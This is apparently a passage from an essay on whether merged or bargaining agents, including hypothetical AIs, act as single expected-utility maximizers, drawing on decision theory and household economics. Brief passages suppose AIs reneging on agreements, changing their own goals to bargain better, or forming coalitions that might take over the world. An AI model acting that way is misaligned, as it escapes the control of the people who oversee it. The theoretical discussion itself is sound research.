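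In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen applied Bradley's test to whole plans and added a second condition. Under his version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan must pass the test among the plans still open, and it must not have been worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. Suppose Clara starts with pepperoni, swaps it for anchovy, and is then offered mushroom. She can't rank mushroom against anchovy, so Bradley's test alone would let her accept and end up with a pizza she likes less than her first one. The second condition rules this out, because mushroom was already worse than pepperoni when she could still have kept the pepperoni. The condition only narrows her choice where her preferences leave it open, so it never requires her to choose something she likes less.

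Petersen proved that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds both for agents who make a new plan at every step and for those who reason backwards from the last step. It also covers choices whose results depend partly on chance, but for agents who make a new plan at every step, the chance of an event must then not depend on what they plan to do after it. Petersen (2024) stressed in the summary of a talk at Oxford that the standard rule for incomplete preferences does not give the same protection to agents who reason backwards. *Theory and Decision* has since accepted Petersen's paper on the subject.

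The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objected to a similar rule because, he argued, an option someone has already passed up gives them no reason to choose one way or another now. Once Clara has anchovy, the pepperoni is gone, and nothing still available is better than mushroom. This objection has less force against agents who can bind themselves. Clara could commit at the start to a plan that never ends in mushroom, without having to rank anchovy.

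Clara's earlier choices might still close her gaps by restricting her later ones. Petersen argued that this does not happen if she knows what choices may lie ahead, because she picks a whole plan at the outset, when every acceptable plan is open to her. If she is surprised by options she had never considered, her past choices can dictate what she chooses, but Petersen proved a limit to this. If the options divide into classes so that she can rank any two within a class and none across classes, then however many choices she faces, she can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are classes. With only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy on the menu, there are two classes, and she can always choose freely between pepperoni and anchovy. The proof does not cover surprises combined with chance events. It also requires the options to divide into such classes, which they no longer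 do if sausage is added to the menu, because Clara can rank sausage against everything.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that an agent like Clara picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if her preferences were complete, so the gaps close immediately instead of gradually. Petersen replied that if Clara chooses anchovy today, that doesn't show that she prefers it, since she might choose pepperoni if she faced the same decision again. An observer can always find a complete ranking that fits what Clara did on one occasion, but it will be a poor guide to what she does next.

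### Foresight is not enough for two

Petersen also questioned whether the two sides were discussing the same thing. He said building a group out of several agents differs from building one agent whose preferences have gaps. Wentworth thought the argument for groups should also apply to single agents, but said he had never worked through the mathematics.

The pizza example suggests that it does not carry over. Suppose that John and David have all of Clara's foresight, and that they have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni. John can see that once they have anchovy, David will veto the second swap. That would leave them with anchovy, which is worth 1 to John, so he vetoes the first swap. They keep the mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni and know how to get it. Unlike Clara, who decides alone, they need a binding promise from David not to veto the second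 swap, much as Rose and Bill needed promises to exchange their caps.

The gaps are also different. Clara has no complaint either way if a coin decides whether she gets anchovy or pepperoni, but if the coin decides for John and David, one of them wins and the other loses. Their gap consists of two opposed preferences, so each can offer the other something in return for a concession.

Thornley and Petersen therefore have a strong answer to the claim that any capable agent will fill the gaps in its preferences, but a weaker one to the claim that contracts give a group one set of preferences. Members who can bind themselves have good reason to settle on a Pareto-optimal plan, and every such plan maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. But if a new topping becomes available, John and David may have to bargain again, and they could choose different weights.

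### Markets and the representative agent

Economists face the same question when they model a whole market as a representative agent, an imaginary consumer whose purchases equal everyone's combined. Suppose Alice spends three quarters of her money on bread and the rest on wine, while Bob spends a quarter of his on bread and the rest on wine. Together they spend 50 on bread if they have 50 each, but 65 if Alice has 80 and Bob has 20. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so a single consumer with fixed tastes would have bought the same amount of bread.

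Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes the distribution of wealth as a hidden variable in a market. Two markets can look the same from outside and still buy different things, because their histories have made different people rich. In Wentworth's sense, a market also has no preference between two distributions of wealth, because anyone who would lose from a transfer would veto it.

A market does act like one consumer under special conditions. One is that Alice and Bob would both spend an extra pound in the same way, so it makes no difference which of them has it. With the tastes above, fixed shares of total wealth are also enough. If their shares are equal, for example, they always spend half of their joint wealth on bread, as one consumer might.

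Contracts could bring a market closer to this condition. If Alice and Bob could insure each other in advance against every change in their fortunes, they could fix the weight that each of their interests would receive from then on. *Why Not Subagents?*, alternatively titled "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences" for economists, includes the challenge "if there's no representative agent, then why aren't you rich yet?" When a market lacks a single set of preferences, its members are missing a contract that would benefit them all, and whoever arranged it could charge a fee. But if nobody has made a fortune this way, the reason may be that such contracts are expensive to write, or that people hide what terms they would accept.

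Even when a market behaves exactly like one consumer, that imaginary consumer, called the representative agent, can prefer one situation to another when every real person in the market has the opposite preference. Alan Kirman pointed this out in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). Economists infer the representative agent's tastes from total purchases. But when prices change, income may also move from some people to others, and the effect on the totals can look like a matter of taste. A government that relied on the representative agent to choose between two policies might then pick the one that everybody likes less. John and David's contract can't cause this problem, because it settles only the comparisons on which they disagree. Since they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, the pair does too.

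## The case that the union is not a single maximizer

A group can rank every pizza on a menu without having decided how to rank gambles between them. Gambles matter for mergers because two agents who want incompatible things may agree only to a coin toss. Dai illustrated this with two rational AIs that would refuse to build an expected-utility maximizer together but would build something that broke the rules of decision theory.

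### Paperclips or staples

One of Dai's AIs gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function, but for staples. They can't both succeed. A war might leave both with 0, and an even split would, because 50% is below the threshold each of them needs.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities. It could make either enough paperclips, with a 95% chance of success, or enough staples, with a 94% chance. Paperclips have the higher expected value, 0.95 against 0.94, so the successor makes only paperclips. The staple AI can expect nothing from this merger, so it will refuse if it has even a 30% chance of winning a war.

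Both AIs would accept a successor that tossed a fair coin and pursued the winner's goal. The paperclip AI could then expect 0.475 and the staple AI 0.47, which are both better than 0.3. But these add up to only 0.945, while making paperclips for certain gives 0.95, so a successor that maximizes the sum would skip the toss and make paperclips. Weighting the AIs' utilities differently doesn't help. With weights *a* and *b*, paperclips score 0.95*a*, staples score 0.94*b*, and the toss scores the average of the two, which can't exceed the larger. Weights in the ratio 94 to 95 would make all three scores equal, but then the successor would have no reason to prefer the toss. If it later learned that staples were slightly easier to make than it had thought, it would make only staples.

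The coin need not be fair. If the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of winning a war and the staple AI had a 20% chance, the paperclip AI would reject a fair toss. A toss that favours paperclips 70% of the time gives the paperclip AI about 0.67 and the staple AI about 0.28, which is better than war for both.

No utility function would make a maximizer strictly prefer the coin toss to both certainties, because that preference violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if an agent likes one option at least as much as another, replacing the second with the first as a prize in a gamble makes the gamble no worse for that agent. Suppose the successor likes paperclips at least as much as staples. If we replace staples with paperclips in the toss, the gamble gets no worse, and it yields paperclips whichever way the coin lands. Paperclips for certain are therefore at least as good as the toss.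 If the successor prefers staples, the same reasoning shows that staples for certain are at least as good as the toss.

Dai concluded that standard decision theory suits individuals, whereas AIs may have to represent groups, either because they result from mergers or because their designers built them to serve a whole society. (He gave another example, about the combination of a safe, in which the AIs disagree about facts.)

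### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists had been arguing about a similar case since the 1960s. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi 1955), social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond objected to what this implies about chance in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's article. Suppose one policy gives Alice a utility of 1 and Bob 0 for certain, while another tosses a fair coin to decide which of them gets the 1. If they count equally, the sum is 1 under both policies, so a society that follows Harsanyi is indifferent. Diamond preferred the coin because it gives Bob a fair chance. He was willing to apply the principle behind this indifference to a person's own choices, but not to a society's.

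A defender of Harsanyi can answer that Diamond described the outcomes too coarsely. Perhaps an outcome in which Alice wins the prize in a fair coin toss is better than one in which she gets it by decree. If so, a society can prefer the coin toss and still maximize expected utility, because fairness is one of the things it values.

That answer doesn't work well for Dai's AIs, which have no interest in fairness. The staple AI insists on a toss only because it would otherwise get nothing. To describe their successor as a maximizer, we would have to give it a preference for fair tosses that neither maker has. It would then prefer paperclips after a toss to paperclips without one, although both makers are indifferent between the two. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, so this successor could not be the maximizer his theorem describes.

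### Tossing the coin first

The AIs can avoid the problem by tossing the coin before they build the successor. They hand their resources to a caretaker machine, which tosses a coin that both trust and then builds an ordinary maximizer of paperclips or staples, depending on the result. This successor obeys all the axioms.

The members would usually do better to toss a coin to set their weights than to choose a dictator. Suppose Alice and Bob must decide who gets an indivisible prize worth 1 to each, and must also divide the unit of steel from the earlier example. If they toss a coin to choose a dictator, each can expect only 0.5 from the steel, whereas an even split would give each about 0.71. If they instead toss it to decide whether the weights are 51 to 49 in Alice's favour or in Bob's, the winner gets the prize, and the steel is still split about 52 to 48.

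This procedure produces a successor that is a maximizer, but the procedure itself is not one. Before the toss, the two AIs would together prefer a gamble between paperclips and staples to a guarantee of either, and no maximizer would do that. They could therefore be said to "become a maximizer" only once the coin lands.

The toss also gives the loser a reason to renege. If paperclips win, the staple AI gets nothing from the agreement, so even a small chance of winning a war looks better. Having agreed to the toss gives it no reason to accept the result, because it wants staples, not a reputation for keeping its word. The AIs must therefore give up their resources before the toss, or bind themselves in some other way that still holds after one of them has lost.

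### Multiplying instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematics of rational agency, proposed in 2022 that a group could reasonably prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to getting either one for certain. In his scheme, the group maximizes the product of its members' expected utilities rather than their sum. Nash's bargaining rule is the special case in which the members have equal weight and measure their utilities from the disagreement point.

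Suppose Alice and Bob share a cake, and each one's utility equals the fraction they eat. If Alice gets *x* and Bob gets 1 − *x*, the sum of their utilities is always 1, so a group that maximizes the sum with equal weights is indifferent between all divisions. The product is *x*(1 − *x*), which equals ¼ − (*x* − ½)² and is largest when *x* is ½, so a group that maximizes the product cuts the cake in half. If Alice has weight *a* and Bob has weight *b*, the group maximizes *x*ᵃ(1 − *x*)ᵇ and gives Alice the fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is two thirds of the cake if her weight is twice Bob's.

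If they have to allocate a hat instead, they can't cut it, and giving it to either of them leaves the other with 0, so the product is 0. A fair toss gives each an expected utility of ½, which makes the product ¼, so the group strictly prefers the toss. If the group multiplied the utilities within each outcome and then averaged the products, the toss would also score 0, because one of them ends up without a hat either way.

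The product rule does not need an exchange rate between the members' scales. If Alice doubles all her utilities, every product doubles and the choice stays the same. Unlike the sum, however, the product rule needs a zero point on each scale. If we add 1 to all of Alice's utilities, which changes none of her own choices, the product becomes (1 + *x*)(1 − *x*), and the group gives the entire cake to Bob. The disagreement point can supply the zero, but this gives the members a reason to fight over what would happen without a deal.

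Garrabrant illustrated the conflict with the independence axiom by describing a married couple who are about to move house. Alice would like Atlanta and Bob would like Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which they will take if they can. We can give them these utilities:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| **Bob** | 2 | 5 | 10 |

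Without California, they would choose Boston, whose product is 20, over Atlanta, whose product is 12. Now suppose they have an 80% chance of California and must choose a fallback. If it is Boston, Alice can expect 4 and Bob 9, for a product of 36. If it is Atlanta, Alice can expect 4.4 and Bob 8.4, for a product of about 37. They choose Atlanta, giving Alice the fallback she prefers because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. This reversal violates the independence axiom, under which adding the same chance of California to both options cannot change their order.

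### Why the group has to remember

Suppose the job falls through. If the couple ignore California and recalculate, they will prefer Boston, 20 to 12, and will pay a small fee to switch. They will then have followed the plan they rejected, which had Boston as the fallback, and lost the fee as well. Recalculating causes a worse problem with the hat. Once the coin has awarded it to Alice, the product of their prospects is 0, while another toss would bring it back to ¼. A group that recalculated after each toss would keep tossing the coin and never hand over the hat.

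Garrabrant's solution is for the group to stay with the plan that looked best at the start. The couple still take into account the world in which Bob got his job, even after they learn that they don't live in it. Atlanta was the better fallback from the starting point, so they refuse to pay to switch. Garrabrant would extend this to agreements that nobody made. If the offer disappears before the couple have discussed a fallback, they can ask what they would have chosen and do that.

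It is harder to say how far back they should go. The answer is Atlanta if they judge from a week before the decision on the job, and Boston if they judge from the day after it. The date of a real agreement settles the matter, but Alice and Bob can argue over the date of an imaginary one just as they argued over the city.

A reader objected that the couple's plan was wasteful, because Bob could have insured Alice by promising to pay her if they ended up in Boston. Garrabrant replied that he had deliberately chosen a decision too large for compensation. Where payments are possible, much of the difference between adding and multiplying disappears. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* notes that the Pareto frontier becomes completely flat when both parties have enough money to pay for any change. Under Nash's rule, they then create as much surplus as they can and split it equally. Suppose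 Boston is worth £5,000 more than Atlanta to Bob and £2,000 less to Alice, and they would otherwise go to Atlanta. They should move to Boston, and Bob should pay Alice £3,500, which leaves each of them £1,500 better off. They would also choose Boston if they simply added up the money, so Nash's rule determines only the payment.

Dai's AIs can't easily make such payments, because each values only reaching its own 60%. They could make them only if there were other decisions over which to trade influence. The product rule is therefore most useful when members compete for something indivisible and have nothing else to offer each other.

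### Bargaining over procedures

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, began a broader theory from Garrabrant's argument. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he suggested treating an agent's goals as members of a coalition that bargain with one another, so that a goal can keep the influence it won early even after others have become much cleverer. His examples include the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has had to balance their rights against the benefits of central power.

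He admitted that nothing outside such an agent enforces its bargains, and that later versions of it may lose a great deal by keeping old promises. He tentatively answered that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can hardly expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. This gives it some reason to keep old promises, though less if it no longer needs its future self's cooperation.

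In March 2025 Ngo asked what a group of maximizers would form if they joined together. He considered two agents, Alice and Bob, whose utilities rise in proportion to how much cake they get, and who want a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of those utilities. The successor gives all the cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent, so the smallest incentive could persuade it to give everything to one of them. Ngo found all these results unsatisfactory. Tossing a coin would be fair, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

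He also doubted that members could agree on outcomes in advance, because they can't foresee every situation. He thought they should bargain over how to make decisions and choose a procedure that will also work for problems they haven't thought of. Preferably it should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by reporting its goals and beliefs truthfully, since a member asked for its utilities could simply lie. Ngo compared four forms that a union could take:

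| Form of the union | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A complete joint policy | Pareto-optimal | Gives no guidance on new problems |
| An expected-utility maximizer | Obeys the axioms | Inflexible, and members may have no way to build it |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and members can carry it out themselves | Members can manipulate it, and its behaviour is hard to predict |
| An incentive-compatible procedure | Flexible, workable and resistant to manipulation | Hard to design and to reason about |

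The members might, for example, vote, each take charge of one kind of decision, or let one member choose which of the others will decide. Ngo's favourite illustration is the rule for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Someone who cuts the cake into two pieces they value equally is sure of half by their own standards, even if they know nothing about the other person. But the rule is not fully incentive-compatible. If Alice cares only about size and knows that Bob cares only about the cherry, she can cut a sliver with the cherry on it, which Bob will choose, and keep nearly the whole cake.

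Voting has similar problems. Ngo is attracted to drawing one ballot at random and carrying out that voter's choice, because this encourages compromise. In the earlier example with two prizes, Alice and Bob each expect 6 if each votes to take both prizes. If both vote to give each prize to whoever values it more, they get 10 each. But if Bob votes for the compromise, Alice can expect 11 by voting to take both prizes, so they need a binding promise to get 10 each. Ngo also noted that voters who can bargain have a reason to start with extreme positions as a way to win concessions.

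Ngo hopes that more elaborate procedures of votes and rules will have beliefs and goals of their own, though simpler ones may not seem to. Members could bet on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what to value. We could then read the union's beliefs from the odds and its goals from the votes. He conjectures, but has not proved, that idealized maximizers would often settle on a procedure like this.

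### Would an efficient merger be a maximizer anyway?

One reader defended the indifferent successor by arguing that an agent that values each cake equally should accept a deal that gives it slightly more than twice as many cakes half the time and none otherwise. Suppose the pair has 2 units of money a month. In half the months Alice's cakes cost 1 and Bob's cost 2, and in the other half the prices are reversed. If they divide the money equally, each gets one cake in a cheap month and half a cake in an expensive one, an average of 0.75. If the successor buys only the cheaper cakes, each person gets two cakes in half the months and none in the rest, an average of 1, so the rule that looked arbitrary is better for both.

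Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers but thought it would fail under slightly less ideal conditions. An agent that learned it would get no more cake would want to leave. Outsiders could also interfere. If one of Alice's friends offered the pair cheap pies on the condition that Alice eat them, the successor would spend Bob's money on feeding Alice.

Another reader generalized the argument. Two AIs would want a merger on the Pareto frontier, where every point maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. They would need to flip a coin between maximizers only where the frontier is flat. The reader expected most real frontiers to curve, because few agents care only about one cake.

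Diminishing returns curve the frontier, as in the steel example, so a maximizer can divide things evenly without special concern for fairness. But not every goal has diminishing returns. Dai's AIs get nothing from a share below 60%, and another participant in the discussion put most weight on goals whose value grows in proportion to resources. If two agents with proportional goals also face the same costs, their frontier is flat.

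Ngo's reply was about trust, and it also applies to curved frontiers. He imagined two people merging, as in a marriage. If they divide the decisions between them, some of their choices will conflict, and the result will not be Pareto-optimal. They could avoid this if one of them made every decision and gave due weight to the other's wishes, but the other would have no assurance that this would continue. Each therefore keeps some control and accepts the inefficiency, much as countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition.

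Dai replied with Freeman's idea that the AIs could jointly supervise the construction, so that they would not have to trust each other with power. Ngo thought this would help only if a program contained an explicit utility function that the parties could inspect and combine. They would still have the same problem, he thought, with a neural network, whose goals are spread across its parameters. The critics were thus considering every merger that could in principle exist, while Ngo considered only those that the existing agents could construct without giving one of them too much power. The critics are right that members have no reason to accept waste if they can make any promise binding, including a promise about how a successor will treat them.

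A further critic doubted that coalitions would last. He compared them to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialized organisms that cooperate so closely that a casual observer sees one animal. He expected the members of successful coalitions to be similarly reduced to parts of a single whole, and suggested that they might even pick a leader at random. Ngo answered that a randomly chosen leader would be far from Pareto-optimal. He conceded that coalitions and single maximizers would come to behave alike at the limit of perfect planning, but claimed that even agents far more capable than people would fall well short of that limit.

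### A model in which members gain

Ngo later worked on a mathematical model of how agents might combine. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent by the probability that it brings about each possible outcome. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, so it most prefers the outcome it is most likely to bring about. The paper uses logarithms because neural networks are usually trained with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer.

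Suppose that Alice and Bob each choose drinks in this way. They can combine by averaging their probabilities, which amounts to picking one of them at random to decide. Or they can multiply their probabilities, take the square root and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

| | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | Alice's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
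| Bob alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | |
| Averaging | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |
| Multiplying | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 |

Averaging exposes Alice to cocoa, which she dislikes, while multiplying favours the drink they both like. Bob's results mirror hers, so both do worse with averaging and better with multiplying. Lee and colleagues prove that whenever averaging makes some members better off, it makes others worse off. Multiplying can make every member better off, but only if there are at least three outcomes, and for some groups no choice of weights will do this.

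To see why it fails for two outcomes, suppose the only drinks are tea and coffee, and Alice chooses tea less often than Bob. Any combination of Alice and Bob will choose tea more often than she does and less often than he does. Alice gains from that only if she chooses tea more than half the time, and Bob gains only if he chooses it less than half the time. Both can't be true, since Bob chooses tea more often than Alice.

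Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so this union has a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as Harsanyi's does. It still isn't a maximizer, because it chooses tea only 90% of the time. Alice can gain from joining because she isn't a maximizer either. A maximizer with her tastes would always drink tea and could not do better by joining anyone. The theorem about averaging doesn't count against Dai's coin toss, because it compares the union with what each member would do if it had its own way, and the toss only has to be better than a war.

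Richard Ngo's page at MATS, a research training programme where he supervises junior researchers, describes related projects, including one that treats a person's past, present and future selves as players whose interests partly conflict.

### The pressure to have simple goals

Dai also worried that if maximizers can merge easily, other agents have a reason to turn themselves into maximizers, either to join a coalition that may take over the world or to defend themselves against it. He thought this applied to people and to AIs that share human values, and that they might have to change before they understood what they wanted. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, had also suggested that an AI might have reason to change its own goals to become better at cooperating and bargaining.

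Ngo thought that agents are easy to merge when others can read their goals, whether or not the agents are maximizers. Companies can buy one another partly because their goal is close to a single number, the value of their shares. Royal marriages could unite kingdoms, as in Spain, because the interests of a royal family were much simpler than those of a country. He imagined a small council that controls the future of advanced AI. A dictatorship could join if its dictator got a seat, but a democracy would find it harder to decide whether to give its current leader so much power.

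He was still fairly optimistic. He argued that the universe is large enough to leave plenty for everyone and that few agents want to simplify their goals, so they share an interest in agreeing not to compete in this way. Another participant thought people might not need simple goals at all, since an AI could keep them alive and return their share of resources later without understanding everything they want.

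A shared interest in restraint may not be enough, however. All the agents might prefer that nobody simplified their goals, but each could gain by being the first to do so and joining the strongest coalition. Like Rose and Bill with their caps, they would need a binding agreement to keep their goals complicated. Agents whose goals are difficult to read find such agreements hardest to make.

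## The case that agents stay separate and trade

Agents that can't read one another's goals can still keep what they own and trade. They may prefer this even when a merger would save costs, because merging would take away two protections. A trader can stop trading with a partner who cheats, and an owner can decide what to do with her property when something happens that no agreement covers.

### What an agent gives up by merging

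Suppose Alice wants to exchange 100 tonnes of steel for Bob's tools. If she delivers the steel in ten instalments and stops as soon as he fails to send tools in return, she can lose at most 10 tonnes. If she hands all 100 tonnes to a successor agent that replaces them both, and that agent turns out to favour Bob, she loses everything and has nothing left to bargain with. So she needs far more confidence in a merger than in any single trade.

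Alice could also be wrong about what she wants. In an earlier example, she could reach a utility of 0.65 as a separate trader and 0.71 by merging into a successor. Suppose she has misdescribed her goal with probability *p*. A successor with the wrong goal would give her a utility of 0, while as a trader she could correct the mistake without losing any utility. Her expected utility from merging is then 0.71 × (1 − *p*), which falls below 0.65 once *p* exceeds about 8.5%.

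Alice could ask for a successor that pursues whatever she would want after further thought. But somebody would have to decide what that is, and Bob would want a say, because any revision of her goal could change what the successor does with his resources. As long as Alice stays separate, she can change her mind without asking anyone. This freedom is useless to a paperclip maximizer that is certain of its goal, but it is useful to people and might be useful to many other agents.

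### Why firms exist, and why they stop growing

Economists have asked a similar question about companies. If prices direct production well, why do people form firms in which managers give orders? *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) points out that a worker who moves from one department to another does so because he is told to, not because prices have changed. Coase's answer was that using a market has costs, including that of finding out the prices. A firm also replaces many separate contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions in return for a wage. This is especially useful over long periods, when the buyer of a service can't yet say exactly what he will need.

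Dai's case for merger relied on a similar saving, but Coase's worker agrees to obey only within limits. Coase wrote in a footnote that a contract without limits would be voluntary slavery, and cited a legal authority who held that it would be void. An employee also keeps his savings and usually his right to resign. People in a firm therefore hand over much less than Dai's AIs would.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) sets out a puzzle that Coase's argument leaves. Suppose a firm buys its supplier. It could keep the old owner on as manager, pay the same prices as before and let him keep his division's profits. The only change would be that the buyer could now step in whenever this was useful. The merged firm should do at least as well as the two separate ones, so why doesn't every firm merge with its suppliers?

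Grossman and Hart's answer begins with the gaps in contracts. Suppose a publisher orders a print run, and the contract doesn't mention a second one. If the publisher later wants more copies, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print them. Grossman and Hart use the term "residual rights of control" for the rights to make decisions that a contract leaves open, and they treat ownership as having these rights. A firm that buys its supplier can't promise to intervene only when that is useful, because the promise would have to cover decisions that nobody could describe in advance. The supplier's manager knows this, so he puts less effort into anything the new owner might later take from him.

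### A power plant and a coal mine

Hart's Nobel lecture, published as *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two owners sign a long-term coal contract that doesn't specify how much ash the coal may contain. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. The mine owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant owner even more. Economists call this hold-up. A plant owner who expects it may decide not to build next to the mine.

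Suppose, for example, that the plant's owner can spend 30 on a special boiler that will save 50 if the mine supplies clean coal. Once she has paid for it, the mine's owner can refuse to supply clean coal until they agree on a new price. If she expects them to split the 50 equally, she won't build the boiler, because she would spend 30 to get 25.

She could avoid this by buying the mine and ordering clean coal. But suppose its former owner, who now works for her, has an idea for a better way to dig. Developing it would take effort he values at 30 and would save 55. As the owner he would have kept all 55, but as an employee he needs her permission, and she can demand half. He would get 27.5 for effort worth 30, so he keeps the idea to himself.

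| Arrangement | Special boiler | Better digging | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | No | Yes | 25 |
| The plant buys the mine | Yes | No | 20 |
| A contract that covers both projects | Yes | Yes | 45 |

With these numbers, the firms should stay separate. If the better digging method saved only 45, its net gain would be 15, and the plant should buy the mine. Grossman and Hart let people invest a little more or less, and they find a similar trade-off. Joint ownership tends to be best when one side's effort matters much more than the other's, and separate ownership when both matter.

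Grossman and Hart checked the theory against the American insurance industry, where either the company or the agent who sells its policies may own the list of clients. An agent who owns the list can take clients to another insurer, so he has more reason to look after them. This incentive should matter most when clients often decide whether to renew. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance, which clients renew often, but only about 12% for life insurance, which tends to run for much longer. The pattern fits the theory, although they also discuss a rival explanation based on who pays for advertising.

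The theory applies less directly to the kind of merger Dai had in mind. When the plant buys the mine, the mine's former owner still wants money for himself, and his effort falls because he expects to lose some of what it earns. A successor that the agents build together has no such employee if it has only one goal. But the agents might still waste resources before they merge. In Grossman and Hart's model, people invest badly because they prepare for what would happen if talks failed, even though talks never fail. Agents who expect to negotiate a merger could likewise spend heavily on weapons they will never use, because a stronger disagreement point would give them larger weights in the successor's goal.

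### What happens when members can leave

Suppose Alice and Bob stay separate but agree to share one unit of steel every year with equal weights. As in the earlier steel example, each gets a utility of about 0.71 a year. Under full commitment, they keep these weights permanently. Under limited commitment, either can leave when they would be better off leaving. In *Household Intertemporal Behavior*, an early version of an article on how couples spend and save, Mazzocco worked out what each case implies.

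In the fifth year, a rival offers Alice a partnership worth 0.8 a year from then on. If she is fully committed to Bob, she has to refuse. Otherwise, Bob must match the offer or lose her. He can match it by giving her 64% of the steel, because √0.64 is 0.8. The remaining 36% is worth √0.36, or 0.6, to him, which he will accept if he would do worse alone. The weights have moved from 1:1 to 4:3 in Alice's favour.

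If the rival withdraws the offer a year later, the weights don't change back, because Bob kept Alice by promising her the larger share in every later year. The weights change again only when one of them could do better outside, for example if Bob gets an offer worth more than 0.6 a year. Both would have ruled out such changes at the start if they could have. If each was equally likely to get the better offer, each could expect the average of 0.8 and 0.6, which is 0.70, slightly less than 0.71.

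A pair like this may waste very little, but it has no fixed utility function. An outsider who treated the pair as one agent would see its preferences change whenever somebody made one of its members a good offer.

Even full commitment does not always make a couple behave like an ordinary individual. Mazzocco proved that a couple's utility function is independent of how power is divided between them only if they are equally patient, hold the same beliefs and have closely matching attitudes to risk. Suppose Alice is impatient and Bob is patient. A plan they make at the start will give Alice more in the early years and Bob more later. If they instead renegotiate every year as equals, each new plan will again give Alice more straight away, and the couple will seem to keep putting off saving, although neither of them has changed.

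*Consume now or later?* studies whether differences in patience between consistent individuals could explain why some households seem inconsistent over time. It reports that a model allowing limited differences in patience could account for the choices of 98.4% of the households in its sample. However, the data covered only a short period, so the model had few chances to fail.

### What couples do

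Couples are a useful test case because they bargain, share resources and can partly bind themselves. Economists long used a unitary model of the household, which treats a couple as one maximizer with one budget. If the model is right, it makes no difference which partner receives a sum of money, because they pool it all. The main alternative is the collective model, in which each partner has separate preferences and the couple always reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome. This model doesn't specify how they bargain, and the weight given to each partner's preferences may depend on who earns what.

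In the late 1970s, a British reform transferred a substantial child allowance to wives, which let economists test whether couples pool their money. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) compared what families bought before and after the change. It found that families spent relatively more on clothing for women and children afterward, and less on clothing for men. Childless couples, whom the reform did not affect, showed no similar shift, which suggests that changes in tastes or prices were not the cause.

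The result counts against the unitary model and also bears on whether couples commit to fixed weights. Many of these couples had married before the reform. If they had fixed their weights permanently at the wedding, moving the same money from one partner to the other should not have changed what they bought.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, used a subtler test. Suppose the price of bread rises by a penny, and a shopper receives just enough money to make up for it. If she maximizes one utility function, her purchases of wine will change by the same amount as her purchases of bread would if wine had risen by a penny instead. A couple can break this rule, because a price change may also give one partner more power. But two people have only one balance of power between them, so if their decisions are efficient, they can break the rule only in a particular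 way. In Canadian surveys of household spending, single people followed the rule, while couples broke it in a way consistent with efficient bargaining.

This is perhaps the best evidence that agents can cooperate well without becoming a single maximizer. Single people passed the stricter test, so the couples' failure is unlikely to come from a general fault in the method. The evidence that couples are efficient is weaker, since a statistical test can miss real waste.

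Someone who plans ahead has already allowed for income she expects, so her spending shouldn't jump when it arrives. Mazzocco found that in two large American surveys, single people's spending fitted this prediction but couples' spending did not. Limits on borrowing could also make spending follow income, but they should affect single people too.

This comparison could not show whether the couples lacked commitment or merely had different tastes. Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, devised a test to separate the two explanations. Under full commitment, whatever gave each partner bargaining power at the start affects how the couple responds to changes in their total spending, but it has no separate effect on how that spending grows. If the partners can't commit, changes in their relative power do have a separate effect on that growth. Mazzocco found this effect in American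 spending data and rejected full commitment.

### Six per cent of the harvest

Striking evidence of waste comes from farms in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives manage separate plots. Udry (1995), in *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, studied 150 households in six villages, with usable records for 4,655 plots over three growing seasons. He compared plots on which members of the same household grew the same crop in the same year. If the household used its resources efficiently, similar plots should have had similar yields whoever managed them.

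Women's plots yielded less than similar plots managed by men, by over 30% of the average yield. The women were no worse at farming, but their plots received much less labour from men and children, and almost all of the manure went to the men's plots. Since each extra load of manure on the same field adds less than the one before, moving some of it to the women's plots would have increased the total harvest. Udry estimated that households could have grown 5.89% more of the crops they shared by redistributing the labour and fertilizer they already used.

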